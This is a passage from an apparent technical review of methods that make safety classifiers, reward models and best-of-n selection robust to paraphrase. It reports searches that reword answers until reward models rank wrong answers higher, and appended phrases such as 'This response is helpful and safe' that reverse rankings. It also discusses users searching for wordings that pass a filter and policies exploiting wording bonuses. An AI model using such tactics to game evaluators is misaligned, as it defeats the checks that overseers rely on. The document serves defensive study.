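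In this example the skew is 0.85, so most scores are low and a few are high. The rule then sets the target at the 25th percentile, which is 0.25. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it uses the 40th percentile, which is also a cautious choice. If most scores are high and a few are low, it uses the 75th percentile, so the classifier learns to ignore isolated low scores.

Leaning towards caution is meant to keep a few unusually high scores from making the classifier rate a harmful response as safe. Training towards the mean often gave the lowest flip rates, but by pushing scores up. In some models, no response remained in the lowest quarter of the scale. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, fell by about 1 percent on average with either the mean or the median as the target. With the skew-based target, it rose for five of the six classifiers, and by 1.6 percentage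 points on average.

The flip rate in this study is the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase changes the label. Training lowered it from 28–51 percent to 7–25 percent, depending on the classifier. These figures give equal weight to three groups of responses, those first rated confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe. Fewer than 1 percent of the confidently safe responses flipped before training, so nearly all the improvement comes from the other two groups.

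The results were less consistent on styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. The flip rate fell in 14 of 18 combinations of classifier and confidence group and rose in the other four. Among responses that Granite Guardian 8B first rated safe with high confidence, the rate rose from 19 to 27 percent. These flips were from safe to unsafe, so the cautious target may have led the classifier to reject harmless text in unfamiliar styles.

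Training for consistency can also erase a distinction that the classifier should keep. In the earlier pair about people returning to their own country, training changed Llama Guard 8B's safety score from 0.50 to 0.19 for the milder, bureaucratic sentence and from 0.02 to 0.06 for the taunt. The scores moved closer together mainly because the classifier now treated the bureaucratic sentence as unsafe too.

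The training adjusts only a small set of added weights and runs on a single GPU with 32 GB of memory. The researchers tested the trained classifier on ordinary and stylised paraphrases, but they did not search for wordings it would wrongly pass or use reinforcement learning to train a model against it.

Temperature scaling is cheaper still, but it does not make labels more stable. It divides the log-odds by a constant T:

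p_T = σ( log( p / (1 − p) ) / T )

Scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so no label changes. The study reports fewer flips among ambiguous responses after scaling, with ShieldGemma's rate falling from 50 to 3 percent. The rate falls because scaling changes which responses count as ambiguous. Any paraphrase labelled differently from its original before scaling is still labelled differently afterwards.

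### Correcting scores with a sparse autoencoder

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests corrections on paraphrases found by a search. The search identifies the five tokens in each answer that most affect the reward, and GPT-4o rewords the text at those positions. This repeats until the reward model scores the wrong answer higher, up to a limit of 15 rounds.

On a set of harmlessness comparisons, the search reversed between 31 and 53 percent of the rankings that four reward models had originally got right. Ordinary paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of the models in reWordBench by 8 to 16 points. The models and texts differ, but the contrast suggests that testing random paraphrases can greatly understate how often a search can reverse a ranking. Some of the reversals may be deserved, though. In one example, advice to someone who drinks to relax is reworded to begin "Wow, it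 seems like alcohol is your go-to", a flippant opening for such a reply.

The correction uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. With h as the internal state and z as the list of features, it computes

z = ReLU( W₁h + b₁ ), ĥ = W₂z + b₂

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping few features active. The researchers used 16,384 features, in the hope that some would correspond to the superficial traits that had misled the reward model.

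#### Detecting manipulated pairs

A small classifier learned to tell paraphrases found by search from the original pairs. For Skywork's Llama 8B reward model, it was 94.6 percent accurate using the autoencoder's features and 50.9 percent accurate, about chance, using the raw internal states.

Accuracy fell to 72.5 percent when Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing. A useful control would test it on GPT-4o paraphrases that leave the ranking unchanged. If it flagged those too, a developer could not use it to find unstable verdicts, because it would flag nearly any text that a language model had reworded.

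#### Restoring the right ranking

The researchers tried two ways to correct the scores: steering and a learned correction. Steering suppresses the 200 features that the paraphrases found by search raised most. The learned correction adds a weighted sum of all the features to the reward. The weights are trained to restore the right ranking of manipulated pairs while changing the scores of unaltered answers as little as possible.

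The table's third column gives the share of reversed rankings that each method restored. The fourth gives the share of unaltered pairs still ranked correctly, which was 100 percent before correction. The last gives accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test.

| Reward model | Method | Restored (%) | Unaltered pairs correct (%) | RewardBench 2, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | Steering | 29.5 | 85.8 | 87.0, 81.4 |
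| Skywork Llama 8B | Learned correction | 20.5 | 93.8 | 87.0, 87.1 |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | Steering | 44.0 | 76.8 | 83.0, 59.6 |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | Learned correction | 33.3 | 93.5 | 83.0, 83.0 |
| Beaver 7B | Steering | 25.5 | 92.3 | 27.8, 28.4 |
| Beaver 7B | Learned correction | 65.3 | 85.2 | 27.8, 31.8 |

Even these modest recovery rates may have little to do with finding the right features. The search stops as soon as the ranking reverses, so the wrong answer often leads only slightly, and almost any change to the scores could restore some of the rankings. A control experiment on a fourth reward model supports this explanation. Suppressing 200 randomly chosen features restored 34.8 percent of rankings, compared with 35.4 percent for the selected features.

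The method works better against added claims of quality than against paraphrasing, which spreads its changes across the whole answer and makes them harder to isolate. The researchers appended phrases such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to worse answers, and warnings to better ones. For Skywork's Llama 8B model, the learned correction restored 81.3 percent of the rankings these phrases had reversed, and 68.7 percent when the phrases were not used to learn the correction.

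All the searches in the study targeted the uncorrected reward models. Someone trying to exploit a corrected model would search again using its new scores, and a policy trained on those scores would in effect do the same. The study tested neither case. The correction doesn't require retraining the reward model, but a developer has to train an autoencoder on about 16 million tokens, build a set of manipulated pairs and run the autoencoder on every answer.

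### Editing the output layer

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, change only the last step of a reward model, where it multiplies its internal state h by a list of weights w to get the score. They start from pairs in which the model prefers a bad answer to a good one, and proceed as follows:

1. Subtract the good answer's internal state from the bad answer's.
2. Average these differences over all the pairs with the same kind of fault, which gives one direction per fault.
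3. Reduce the weights along those directions:

w_new = w − αPw

Here P projects w onto the space that the directions span, and α is the strength of the edit.

Suppose the bad answers score 2 points higher than the good ones on average in the pairs used to find a direction. After the edit, the average gap is (1 − α) × 2. At α = 1 the two tie, and at α = 1.25 the bad answers score half a point lower. The researchers chose values from 1.10 to 2.50 for the eight reward models they edited, so the edited models penalise the pattern instead of ignoring it. If the pattern also occurs in good answers, those answers lose points, and a policy could gain reward by writing in the opposite way.

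The benchmark in this study contains 1,203 pairs, most of them answers to legal questions. Most of the bad answers change the content, for example by citing invented cases or reversing the burden of proof. The fault closest to pure rewording is "legalese padding", which keeps the legal conclusion but makes the language heavier. The original reward models preferred the plainer version in 61 to 87 percent of these pairs. Only two of the eight edits targeted this fault; one estimated its direction from three examples and the other from four.

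All eight edits targeted the removal of hedges such as "likely", which changes an answer's certainty as well as its wording. Six of the original models preferred the properly hedged answer more than half the time, but one preferred it in only 21 percent of pairs.

On the targeted faults, Liu and colleagues report that editing raised models' rate of preferring the good answer by an average of 21.1 points, although the gains in their results table average 24.0. Fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with general preference data helped much less. On the other faults, they report in the text that all eight models improved, but their table shows declines of 0.4 to 1.9 points for three of them.

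Scores on the hard part of RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, rose for seven of the eight models. But the researchers considered this benchmark when choosing α, so it is not an independent check.

A further experiment suggests that removing a general preference for style would not be enough. The researchers estimated a style direction by comparing the longest good answers with the shortest. Removing only this direction lowered the preference for good answers on the targeted faults by 0.8 points on average, while removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. Length is a crude measure of style, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a single correction would work for all differences in wording.

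The method needs only 157 training pairs and doesn't retrain the reward model, and the edited model scores answers as fast as before. It works only on reward models whose weights are available and whose score is a weighted sum of the internal state, so it can't be used on an LLM judge. Liu and colleagues tested it on fixed pairs but did not test it on random paraphrases, in best-of-n selection or in reinforcement learning.

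### Penalising unfamiliar answers in best-of-n

A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from, and a large best-of-n search finds more of them. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* leaves the reward model alone and subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity:

cautious score = r(x, a) − λ | g(x, a) − h(x, a) |²

Here h is an internal state of the reward model, and g is a smaller network's prediction of it. The small network trains only on typical answers from the policy, so its predictions should be worse on unusual ones. The system then picks the answer with the highest cautious score.

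In the experiments, Llama 3.2 3B wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and the measure was how often the selected answer was correct. The predictor was trained on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard contains other kinds of reasoning problems.

| Questions | Selection by | Peak accuracy (%) | Accuracy with 512 answers (%) |
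|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | Familiarity alone | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| GSM8K | Both | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| MATH-500 | Familiarity alone | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| MATH-500 | Both | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| BigBench-Hard | Familiarity alone | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | Both | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty nearly eliminated the fall in accuracy at large n. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, so there the method mostly reduced the reward model's influence rather than making it more trustworthy.

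The method does worse when the predictor learns to imitate a random network instead of the reward model's internal states. In that setup, accuracy with 512 answers never exceeded 74.9 percent on GSM8K. A predictor that fits too well also does worse, because it predicts even unusual answers accurately and so no longer separates them from ordinary ones.

Familiarity depends partly on wording. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it to 996th, probably because it did not give the final number in the required format. A short, correct answer in the expected format rose from 976th to first. Both changes were improvements, but a correct answer in an unusual format could fall for the same reason. The penalty also would not remove a bonus for a common style. If a tenth of the policy's answers are formal, for example, a bonus for formal wording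 would remain because that wording is already familiar.

The study measured whether the selected answers were correct, not whether scores stayed stable under paraphrase, and it did not test reinforcement learning. Training a policy would also change which answers are typical. A fixed predictor would keep the policy close to its starting point, much as a KL penalty does, while an updated one might come to treat whatever habit the policy had learned as typical. The method requires two extra neural network passes per answer, which can run in parallel and together take about as much compute as the reward.

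### Choosing a remedy by use

| Remedy | Tested on random paraphrases | Tested under selection or search | Tested in reinforcement learning | Added cost of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase penalty | Yes | Best of 64 | No | None |
| Safety-classifier consistency | Yes | No | No | Negligible |
| Sparse-autoencoder correction | No | Search against the uncorrected model | No | An autoencoder step per answer |
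| Output-layer editing | No | No | No | None |
| Pessimistic scoring | No | Best of up to 512 | No | Two passes per answer |

The developer should choose the evaluator that is most accurate on reworded text, not the one with the smallest drop in accuracy. The Chat Hard results show that these can be different models. The simplest way to make an LLM judge less sensitive to the wording of its instructions is to average its scores over several equivalent prompts. Replacing a few words to hide who wrote an answer is riskier, since it lowered some judges' overall accuracy.

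Consistency training with the cautious target suits a safety classifier that is used as a filter and faces ordinary variation in wording. The tester should count flips from unsafe to safe separately from flips from safe to unsafe, because the first kind lets harmful text through and the second blocks harmless text. If users can resubmit rejected text, they can search for a wording that passes, so the developer should run such a search against the trained classifier before relying on it.

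In best-of-n sampling, even a partial remedy helps, because the gain from picking the best wording shrinks as the spread of the scores narrows. Developers who can retrain the reward model could reasonably start with a paraphrase penalty, and those who can't could start with pessimistic scoring. Rewording answers before scoring them also removes some of the gain, but may change their meaning. With any remedy, a gold evaluator should check the selected answers at the largest n the system will use.

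**Reinforcement learning.** Making an evaluator less sensitive to wording doesn't always weaken the incentive to exploit wording in training, because GRPO's rescaling can make a small bonus count as much as a large one. Even without that rescaling, halving the 0.4 bonus for formal wording in the earlier example would still leave 45 percent of answers formal at the end of training, compared with 86 percent under the full bonus and 10 percent at the start.

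Wherever the task allows, a developer should prefer to check outputs against known answers or use a judge that has reference answers. Otherwise, the developer can test a repaired evaluator by training two small policies for the same number of steps, one against the original evaluator and one against the repaired one. The repair has worked if the second policy earns at least as high a gold score as the first and has a smaller wording gain when a paraphraser not used in the repair rewords its answers.
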